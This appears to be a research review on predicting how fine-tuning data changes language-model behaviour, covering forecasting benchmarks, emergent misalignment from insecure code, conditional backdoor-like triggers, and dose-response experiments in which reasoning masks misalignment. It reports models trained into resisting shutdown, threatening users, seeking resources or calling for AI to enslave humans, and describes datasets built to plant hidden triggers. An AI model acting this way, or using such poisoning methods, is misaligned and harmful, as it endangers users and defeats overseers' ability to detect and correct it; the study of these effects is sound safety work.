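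The first of these harder questions needs no calculation. The shop fills up while more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, when the two lines cross. The most common wrong answer, given by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when the gap between the lines was widest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a total should have the same shape as the flow that feeds it. In a later experiment, they asked 282 students to draw the number of people in the shop over time. Only 54% drew the right pattern, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

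People still made the same mistake when the problem was very simple. Thirty-seven undergraduates were asked how many people would be in an initially empty shop after each of the first five minutes if 10 entered and 5 left every minute. Eighteen got it wrong, and most of them answered 5 every time, although the number rises from 5 to 25. In a small experiment, replacing the shop with a bathtub that had water flowing in and out didn't help either.

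*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* disputes this interpretation, arguing that the original tasks may have hidden what participants understood. The format probably matters somewhat, but it seems less able to explain why students who could read the graph, or who had only two constant numbers to work with, still confused the flow with the total.

### What reduces the error

Changing the units helped a great deal in the fuel-economy experiments. Larrick and Soll asked 171 adults whether a town should replace 100 cars that do 15 miles per gallon with ones that do 19, or 100 cars that do 34 with ones that do 44. The first plan saves more than twice as much fuel. When people saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose it, but 64% did when they also saw gallons per 100 miles. The table compares this with changes that Cronin and colleagues made to the shop problem. The shop percentages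 are for the question of when the shop was fullest.

| Help given | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gallons per 100 miles shown as well | 25% | 64% |
| Bar chart instead of a line graph | 52% | 69% |
| Table or text instead of a graph | 61% | 51% |
| Simple practice problem first | 8% | 27% |
| Learning that an answer is wrong and trying again, up to six attempts | 16% | 81% |

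The differences for the bar chart, the table or text, and the practice problem could all be due to chance. The gain from feedback is large, but it isn't clear how much the students understood by the end. They learned only that an answer was wrong, so they could have found the right one partly by elimination, and their success rate on the second attempt was no higher than on the first.

Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) found that people's bias in judging exponential growth was much smaller when they saw doubling times instead of growth rates. Lammers and colleagues reduced the bias by taking people through the arithmetic in steps. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) found considerably smaller errors when people saw a shrinking series instead of a growing one, although only about a quarter of those who saw numbers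 gave statistically correct answers.

Changing the units works because it turns a curve into a straight or nearly straight line, which people handle well. Larrick and Soll could choose the right units because they knew the exact formula for fuel use, but an evaluator rarely knows in advance whether log-odds or any other scale will straighten the response curve.

### From students to AI evaluators

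AI evaluators have technical training, but the evidence that training prevents these errors is weak. All the students in the first shop experiment had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites studies that found the growth bias even in people with advanced education in mathematics.

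Experts working in their own field are a better comparison. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports forecasts that 18 specialists in modelling infectious diseases made on 16 and 17 March 2020. Their combined 80% range for reported US cases on 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, and the actual number was 33,404. For 29 March the range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061. Both forecasts were far too low, but this doesn't show that the specialists assumed straight-line growth, because reported cases also depend on how many people get tested, which is hard to predict.

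Evaluators also have statistical software, but it will fit a straight line even to data from a curve. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, point out the same limitation in calculators, which can fix errors of arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how growth works. In their experiment, the amount people would pay for help with arithmetic was hardly related to how much it would benefit them.

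The most important difference is probably that evaluators can run pilot studies and often measure what happens at a higher dose, while participants in a psychology experiment have to guess. Still, the students in the function-learning experiment had 200 trials with feedback, and their accuracy within the practised range did not predict which of them would go wrong outside it.

These experiments give good reason to distrust an evaluator's quick estimate for a dose far from any measured one, but much less reason to distrust an estimate backed by measurements at nearby doses. They don't show how often evaluators assume proportionality in practice. Asking AI researchers to predict the result of a fine-tuning experiment before they see it would test that more directly.

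## Forecasting tests: how well people and AI models predict the effects

Several research groups have asked people or AI models to predict how a language model will behave, and then checked the predictions. Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict the side effects of training data did only slightly better than chance. The best AI forecasters did clearly better, but most of the tests required predicting only whether a behaviour would change, not by how much.

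### A survey before the result was public

In February 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues announced that fine-tuning a model on insecure code had made it broadly misaligned. Before the announcement, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and the respondents didn't know which were real. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's references to Hitler and its hostility to humans.

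After the announcement, some readers said the result was obvious. These claims deserve little weight, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted it. The survey avoids this problem, but the researchers rated their surprise rather than giving probabilities, so we can't tell how many would have thought the result unlikely.

### From one answer to the next

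People who use a language model often judge from one answer whether to trust it with the next question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function. They asked members of the public how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

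When the two questions were paired at random, most people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore focused on pairs likely to change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when this would happen. BERT predicted that people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

These judgements can mislead because models don't always fail where people expect. In one example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which football player was in which position. People then became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

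Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 was the best match for users who rely on a model whenever its answer seems more likely right than wrong. It was the worst for users who need to be 99% sure, because one good answer led people to expect too much of it. The evidence for this second result is fairly weak because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, the expectations came from BERT, not directly from people, and all eight models are now old.

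An evaluator makes the same kind of inference when they read a few good answers from a changed model and conclude that the change was harmless. The study doesn't show how often experts get this wrong, because its participants were members of the public and the models were unmodified.

### Choosing between two research ideas

Experts also struggle to predict which of two changes to an AI system will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They asked 25 researchers in natural language processing which method in each pair had won on more benchmarks. Each of 45 pairs went to five researchers with relevant experience, who spent about nine minutes on it.

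The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers using the same 45 pairs, so that figure is too high. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right 64.4% of the time. It got 7 more of the 45 pairs right than the majority vote did, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points.

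The fine-tuned system did better on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, getting 77% correct. It also got 63.6% on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have read about during training. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which slightly understates the result, because they asked each question twice with the two ideas in opposite orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would have scored 25%.

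The gain from fine-tuning suggests that past results contain information about which methods work, and that the experts weren't using much of it. But picking the better of two ideas doesn't require estimating how much better it is.

### Guessing a dataset's side effects

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, came closest to testing the kind of prediction that evaluators make. The team, from the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built an automated search for training datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on an unrelated subject. The search found 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 questions and answers. Each was meant to produce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or talking as if it were the nineteenth century. After training on one dataset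 of everyday advice, on things like cooking and a child's arithmetic homework, a small model told someone who had been drinking wine that they could definitely drive home.

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most of them PhD students. Each participant read nine datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours every dataset would produce. One dataset was an attention check that openly displayed the behaviour, and four people who got it wrong were excluded. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

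After the study, Ye and colleagues found that each of the 64 datasets produced at least one behaviour besides its target. They therefore scored the answers in two ways, and scored the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable AI models available to them, the same way.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
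| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers beat random guessing by 13 points on the lenient scoring and 8 on the strict one. The 95% intervals are about 14 points wide, so the researchers probably had some ability to predict side effects, but not much. They seem to have taken the task seriously, since they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and were right more often when they said they were confident.

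Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on the lenient scoring, where it got 86%, came from one frequent answer. It didn't name the target behaviour in 82 of its 192 attempts, and in 64 of those it answered "resisting shutdown". That was often correct on the lenient scoring, since 43 of the 64 datasets produced this behaviour. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored 67% and beaten the researchers. Without the credit it got for naming shutdown when that wasn't the target, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 64%, almost the same as the researchers' score.

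Under the strict scoring, which doesn't reward this habit, the model's lead was larger, at 57% to 21%, so it really was better at identifying what a dataset had been built to do. But the 57% depends on how Ye and colleagues selected the datasets. They had already asked three AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to identify each dataset's target. They then chose equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two or all three had got right, which fixed the three models' average strict score at 50%.

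The whole collection was also built to be surprising, so the researchers' 63% isn't an estimate of how often they would be right about ordinary training data. They scored 24 points above chance on datasets where all three AI models had been right, and 5 points above chance where all three had been wrong. They also found it harder to predict the effects of datasets that looked more like real training data.

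Some of these side effects may be hard to predict because they are fragile, and a forecaster who sees only the data cannot predict an effect that comes and goes between training runs. Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset. Datasets whose target all three AI models had identified affected all five new models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for datasets whose target none had identified. When they repeated the training on the same model for a sample of datasets from a follow-up collection, only 66% of the sample passed the test for their target behaviour again.

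The study also bears on the claims that emergent misalignment was obvious. After guessing, the researchers learned the right answers and rated how surprising each was, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.7 for datasets that all three AI models had got right and 3.4 for those that none had. The researchers were therefore only moderately surprised by the results for the second group, even though their own guesses there had hardly beaten chance.

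### Forecasting misalignment before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents AlignmentForecastBench, the largest test of AI forecasters, released in September 2026. It has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery, deception and seeking power. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a given behaviour.

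To find the true answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each behaviour, 20 times each. Every question has exactly one misaligned option. The answer counts as "yes" only if the model passes two tests:

- It chooses the misaligned options more often than before, and the increase is statistically significant.
- The increase is larger than the model's benign drift, meaning the amount its answers change when it trains on harmless data.

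To measure benign drift, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six datasets of accurate questions and answers about subjects like astronomy and law. An increase counts only if it exceeds μ + Kσ, where μ is the average change across these six runs and σ is the standard deviation. They chose K separately for each model so that no more than 5% of harmless runs would wrongly pass. For example, if harmless training raises a model's rate of flattery by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2, an increase has to exceed 0.8 points.

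This is a good use of benign controls, but a "yes" can still reflect a very small increase. Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of the increases that counted were smaller than one percentage point. A forecaster gets the same credit for predicting one of those as for predicting a rise of 40 points.

Chen and colleagues scored forecasters mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The main test had 95 "yes" cases and 331 "no" cases, so a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80 put about 80% of the 31,445 possible pairs in the right order. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every probability wouldn't change it.

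The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, all of which Chen and colleagues had kept out of the forecasters' training. They compared several approaches:

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned, predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading AI models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past questions and answers | 0.68 |
| The past frequency of the behaviour, ignoring the dataset | 0.71 |
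| Leading AI models, also shown how weaker models changed after training on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four signals combined by a simple formula | 0.80 |

Forecasting from past frequency alone beat every leading model that Chen and colleagues asked directly. But this method can't help a developer choose between datasets, because it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given behaviour.

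Real results from other models improved predictions a lot, and most of the improvement came from the first result. This suggests that a developer who can do one small trial run on a weaker model should probably do so before asking an AI model for a prediction.

### How the four-signal forecaster works

The most accurate forecaster combines four numbers. The first (α) is how often the behaviour increased in past fine-tuning runs, and the second (b) is how often the model already chose the misaligned options before fine-tuning. The other two are ratings of the dataset. One AI model inspects the data and writes a short report on any bad patterns, and another rates how coherently the data pushes towards each of the 16 behaviours. The rating for the behaviour being forecast is γ, and the highest of the 16 ratings is B.

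A logistic regression then adds the four signals in log-odds. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the formula is roughly:

log-odds of an increase = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

The forecast is 12% when every signal is at its average. B and γ nearly always rise together. The forecast rises to 48% when both are one standard deviation above average and to 86% when both are two above, and it falls to 2% when both are one below.

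The weight on γ is negative because B and γ carry almost the same information, not because pushing towards a behaviour makes it less likely. Removing γ barely changed the accuracy. Removing both B and γ, so that the forecaster no longer used the contents of the dataset, cut the AUROC to 0.74.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the relation is a straight line in log-odds, and rejected this for three of the four signals. They kept the straight line because more flexible formulas fitted the weaker models better but did worse on the stronger ones, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 against 0.79 for the straight line. A straight line can therefore be the wrong shape and still extrapolate better than a curve, if there isn't enough data to estimate the curve accurately. This result applies to the forecaster's signals, and doesn't show that behaviour responds to the dose of bad data in a straight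 line.

The simple formula also gave better probabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. The formula scored 0.134, and GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, scored 0.206, although it ranked the cases nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. Answering 25% to every question, roughly the share of "yes" answers in the training data, would have scored 0.174. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been at a disadvantage, because Chen and colleagues described the benign-drift rule to it but didn't tell it the threshold for each model.

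Only b differs between models trained on the same dataset, and its weight is small, so the forecaster mostly estimates how risky a dataset is in general. It gives little information about why one model would react more than another to the same dataset.

### Did the forecasts respond to dose?

AlignmentForecastBench includes datasets suited to this question. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, with examples of flattery. As the share of flattery rose, bad behaviours increased in slightly more cases, while the four-signal forecaster's Brier score hardly changed.

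That shows that the forecasts stayed about equally accurate, but not that they rose with the share of bad examples. To check that, we would need the average forecast at each share, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The AI model that rates each dataset gives a separate score for how common and strong the bad examples are, but the formula leaves it out. The share can still affect the forecast indirectly, because the report on the dataset estimates how common each bad pattern is.

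Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which examples to delete. They made two versions of a dataset of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations, one with 244 conversations removed by their method and the other with 244 removed at random, and fine-tuned four models on each. Compared with random deletion, the targeted deletion led to less misalignment on two models and more on GPT-4.1. The fourth model showed too little misalignment to compare. Evidently, knowing that a dataset is risky isn't always enough to identify the examples responsible.

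### Predicting from a model's internal averages

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict a side effect by imitating training instead of reading the data. They run the training examples through the untrained model and average its internal activations at the end of each example. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

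new activation = old activation + strength × average activation from the data

If the data contain a hidden bias towards some behaviour, adding the average should make that behaviour more common. The method takes about 20% as much computing time as fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues tested it on four datasets that seem harmless but shift a model's favourite animal, leader or place. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named the target:

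| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions were close for two targets, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Even the close predictions aren't quite forecasts, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which strength to choose.

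Increasing the strength couldn't have made the Reagan prediction accurate, because the rate starts to fall long before it reaches 98%. In a version that averaged 32 examples, the rate rose from 18.8% at a strength of 1 to 21.4% at 2, then fell to 3.2% at 3, where the model began to produce nonsense.

In a benign control, training on ordinary data with no hidden preference cut the rate from 75.8% to 0.8%. Training on the New York data left it slightly higher, at 3.4%. The prediction was therefore wrong about the overall effect of training, but arguably right that the data's content would push the rate up.

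### Predicting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to small machine-learning programs for eight tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. They asked for half of the changes to improve the results and for the other half to be plausible ideas that would make them worse. They ran each change once, which gave 269 usable results. They then gave five AI models the program, its current score and the exact change to the code, and asked them to predict the new score.

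To compare the tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided every score change by the standard deviation of the real score changes on the same task. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Its R² was 0.49, meaning that a straight line relating its predictions to the outcomes accounts for about half of the variation. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 for dog breeds. On the dog-breed task, Opus 5.5 predicted that one modification would make the score 1.29 standard deviations worse, but the score improved by 1.00 standard deviation.

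Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate the size of effects. They fitted a line that predicts each model's forecast from the actual outcome. A slope of 1 would mean that forecasts grow as fast as outcomes, and for Opus 5.5 the slope was 0.61. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1, so this slope doesn't establish that the forecasts were too small. Suppose every outcome is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a forecaster can see only the first part. The best forecast is then the value of that part. When the forecast is +1, the outcome is either +2 or 0, which averages +1, so the forecasts are the right size. But whenever the outcome is +2, the forecast was only +1, so someone who groups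 the cases by outcome will wrongly conclude that the forecaster underestimates big changes by half.

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let x be the actual change and y the predicted change. The line that predicts y from x has slope

b = cov(x, y) / var(x)

and the line that predicts x from y has slope

c = cov(x, y) / var(y)

Here var is the variance and cov the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities vary together. Multiplying the slopes gives

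b × c = cov(x, y)² / (var(x) × var(y)) = R², and so c = R² / b

If a forecaster is calibrated, outcomes equal the forecasts on average, so the reverse slope, c, is 1 and the slope of the line that Bansal and colleagues fitted, b, equals R². Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so its slope should have been 0.49 if it were calibrated. Its actual slope was 0.61, which is too steep and gives a reverse slope of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. The same calculation gives a reverse slope below 1 for all five models.

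| Model | Direction right | R² | Predictions on outcomes (b) | Outcomes on predictions (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 2 standard deviations, the actual change averaged about 1.6. Outcomes were smaller than predicted on average, although the original slopes seem to show that they were larger.

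Both slopes describe the same data correctly, but they have different uses. The slope that Bansal and colleagues report shows what a model had predicted for changes that turned out to be large. Someone deciding whether to run an experiment has only the prediction, so they need the reverse slope, which means shrinking Opus 5.5's predictions by about a fifth.

The reverse slope is also less affected by noise. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the large outcomes were probably luck. Random noise in the outcomes flattens the line that predicts forecasts from outcomes, but on average it doesn't affect the slope of the reverse line. The exact figures would probably differ for another set of changes, and the tasks were much smaller than training a language model.

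### Response curves, combinations and time

Forecasters in these tests never had to predict a whole response curve, that is, how an effect varies with the size of the change. Ye and colleagues asked which behaviour would appear, Wen and colleagues asked which of two methods would win, and Chen and colleagues asked whether a behaviour would increase. Bansal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared predicted effect sizes with real ones, but for only one version of each change. A forecaster could do well on all of these tests while wrongly believing that doubling the bad data always doubles the harm.

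The flattery datasets in AlignmentForecastBench could test for that belief. Forecasters would predict the rate of misaligned answers for the 10%, 25% and 50% datasets before seeing any results. If they assume a proportional response, they will predict an increase at 50% that is five times the increase at 10%. The real results would show whether that assumption was right.

The forecasters in these tests also never had to predict the joint effect of two untested changes. Some of the changes in the study by Bansal and colleagues built on earlier ones, but the forecasters always saw the measured score of the program so far. The results therefore don't show whether forecasters would simply add the separate effects together.

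The forecasting tests also did not cover how long an effect would last. Both Chen and colleagues and Ye and colleagues tested their models after a single round of fine-tuning, but developers may train a model many more times after adding a dataset.

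## Experiments that change the training data

Several research groups have varied the share of flawed examples in a model's fine-tuning data and measured how its behaviour changes. No forecaster in the earlier tests had to predict such a response curve. The curves vary widely in shape. In some, each extra portion of flawed data has a larger effect than the last, while others are almost flat once a fifth of the data is flawed. The same set of trained models can produce differently shaped curves depending on the prompt or on whether the models reason before answering.

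### Emergent misalignment

Most of this work grew out of an experiment on insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans.

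To measure misalignment, researchers asked a fine-tuned model and the original model eight open-ended questions, including what they would do as ruler of the world, and had an AI judge score the answers for harm and coherence. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

Three comparison datasets helped to show which part of the data mattered. The first paired the same requests with secure code, and the second trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The third kept the insecure code, but users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. None of these made the model misaligned in the same broad way, so neither fine-tuning nor insecure code seems to be enough by itself. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent that the training answers seem to reveal.

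*Conditional misalignment* reports a complication in the teaching comparison. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were framed as material for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of question.

Even data with no visible flaw can widely affect a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil, collected 14,927 number sequences from it, and left the instruction out of the training data. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the sequences produced misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same structure as the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers that GPT-4o had produced without the instruction had almost no effect.

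*Conditional misalignment* also describes a much smaller dataset. In 90 of its examples, the question asked for an unusual format and the answer matched a fact about Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. The other 3,000 examples were ordinary. After training, when a question asked for that format, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally.

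### The same data in different models

The 20% figure is specific to GPT-4o. When Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time and weaker models almost never did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also reports a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of the effect.

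A developer who tests a dataset on a small model could therefore underestimate its effect on a large one. But Betley and colleagues cite later experiments in which training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice misaligned models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

The effect of the same data also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code in two ways. When they adjusted all of its weights, the model gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time. When they used LoRA, a more common method that uses less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights, the rate was 3.4%. The rate was highest, at 10.4%, with the smallest set of added weights, and fell to 1.3% as they made the set larger. They suggest that a small set of weights can't hold a specialised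 solution for insecure code, so training strengthens a broadly bad character that the model can already imitate.

That pattern didn't hold for other data or other model sizes. Training all the weights of the same 32-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice made it misaligned about 22% of the time. Training on insecure code had little effect on the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters, whatever the size of the added set.

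Researchers disagree about how the effect depends on the amount of training. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually master the task before they become misaligned, so stopping early avoids the problem in most cases and keeps over 90% of the task performance. But in Betley and colleagues' runs on an open Qwen model, the insecure-code models began to show more misalignment than the secure-code ones after about 40 training steps, and performance on the coding task kept improving after that. The disagreement may partly depend on how much performance a developer is willing to give up.

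Comparing rates between studies is also risky. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rates depend on the judge and its scoring thresholds as well as on the data. Response curves are easier to interpret when one team measures every dose the same way.

### Kaplan's dose series

Kaplan did this for Qwen3.5-9B and for Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan raised the dose by replacing more of the correct answers to 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful ones, so every model had the same questions and the same amount of training. Each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

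The table shows the percentage-point change in acceptable replies to questions about taking extra resources or access, relative to the same model trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.5 | not tested | not trained |
| 5% | −0.6 | not tested | not trained |
| 7.5% | 0.0 | not tested | not trained |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
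| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 95% | −9.6 | not tested | not trained |
| 99% | −13.6 | not tested | not trained |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The Qwen model trained on data with 75% harmful answers looks unharmed when reasoning is on, but its rate of acceptable replies is 30 percentage points lower when reasoning is off.

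With reasoning off, an evaluator who stopped at 25% harmful data would have measured a fall of 4.7 points. Scaling that in proportion predicts a fall of 18.8 points at 100%, less than half of the measured 42.9. With reasoning on, an evaluator who tested up to 75% would have underestimated the fall by a larger factor. The fall of 1.2 points at 75% predicts a fall of 1.6 at 100%, but the measured fall was 12.1.

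A straight line worked better for Llama. Extending it from the 75% result gives a predicted fall of 24.8 points at 100%. Kaplan trained the 100% model twice from different random starting points, and the falls were 30.6 and 25.3 points. The prediction error is therefore about as large as the difference between the two runs.

Harmful medical advice, which the data taught directly, increased slightly more linearly with dose. With reasoning off, Qwen gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions at the 25% dose, 25% at the 50% dose, 42% at the 75% dose and 54% at full dose. Doubling the result at the 50% dose would have predicted the full-dose result quite well.

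### How much of the bend comes from the scale

Converting the reasoning-off results to log-odds shows how much of their curvature comes from the percentage scale. Kaplan reports that Qwen trained on only correct answers gave acceptable replies 87.8% of the time with reasoning off, so 12.2% were unacceptable. Adding the measured fall in acceptable replies at each dose to this 12.2% gives the rate of unacceptable replies at that dose. The last two columns show how much of the full change had happened by each dose.

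| Harmful share | Unacceptable replies | Log-odds | Share of full change, in points | Share of full change, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.2% | −1.97 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 16.9% | −1.59 | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 27.2% | −0.98 | 35% | 45% |
| 75% | 42.6% | −0.30 | 71% | 77% |
| 90% | 48.3% | −0.07 | 84% | 87% |
| 100% | 55.2% | +0.21 | 100% | 100% |

If the response were proportional, a quarter of the change would have happened at the 25% dose and half at the 50% dose. Measuring the change in log-odds instead of percentage points removes almost half of the gap between the observed and proportional responses at 25%, and about two-thirds of it at 50%. Extrapolating from the 25% result in log-odds predicts a fall of about 27 points at full dose, which is closer than the 18.8 predicted on the percentage scale but still far short of the observed 42.9. Extrapolating from the 50% result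 predicts a fall of 30 points on the percentage scale and 38 points using log-odds.

The remaining bend could be noise. Kaplan's 90% interval for the 25% dose runs from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3. Extrapolated in log-odds, a fall of 9.2 points becomes a fall of about 55 at full dose, so a proportional response in log-odds fits the data. Even a proportional response in percentage points isn't clearly ruled out, because four times 9.2 is about 37, which is inside Kaplan's 95% interval for the full dose, 31.7 to 53.5.

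Repeated measurements also varied. Kaplan retested the 75% model without reasoning in two later experiments and found falls of 20.9 and 22.9 points, compared with 30.4 earlier. The results are strong evidence that the effect is large and grows with the dose, but they don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

The change of scale barely changes the prediction with reasoning on. Extrapolating from the 75% result in log-odds gives a predicted fall of 1.7 points at full dose, instead of 1.6.

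### How reasoning hides the change

Kaplan varied how long the model could reason before it had to answer, to see how much reasoning was needed to hide the effect. Length is measured in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. In a separate run, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully.

| Text before the answer | Change at 75% harmful | Change at 100% harmful |
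|---|---|---|
| None | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| Up to 256 tokens of reasoning | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| Up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | −4.4 | −16.9 |
| None (separate run) | −22.9 | −38.5 |
| Repeated dots (separate run) | −14.9 | −30.8 |
| Repeated sentence (separate run) | −14.7 | −27.8 |
| Up to 256 tokens of reasoning (separate run) | −4.7 | −17.5 |

At 75% harmful data, 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the effect, even though the model usually hadn't finished reasoning when it reached the limit. Longer reasoning hid little more. Filler seemed to hide about 45% as much as real reasoning, but this is uncertain because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no text was statistically significant. An earlier attempt with meaningful filler failed because, after a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, most of the model's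 answers were about the trip.

A ceiling effect may explain some of the hiding. With reasoning on, Qwen trained on correct answers gave acceptable replies 96.6% of the time, which is close to the maximum. If the reasoning-off shifts in log-odds are applied to that baseline, the rate would fall by about 12 points at 75% harmful data and about 20 points at 100%. Kaplan measured falls of 1.2 and 12.1 points. The ceiling could therefore account for more than half of the difference between reasoning on and reasoning off at 75%, but reasoning must have some other effect as well.

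One possibility is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives Qwen's original safety training more chance to influence the answer. Kaplan found that under 2% of replies showed the model reasoning its way to a bad conclusion and then concealing it. Training on harmful answers that include reasoning would help test the first explanation. If it is right, the curve with reasoning on should then look more like the curve with reasoning off.

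### Signals inside the model

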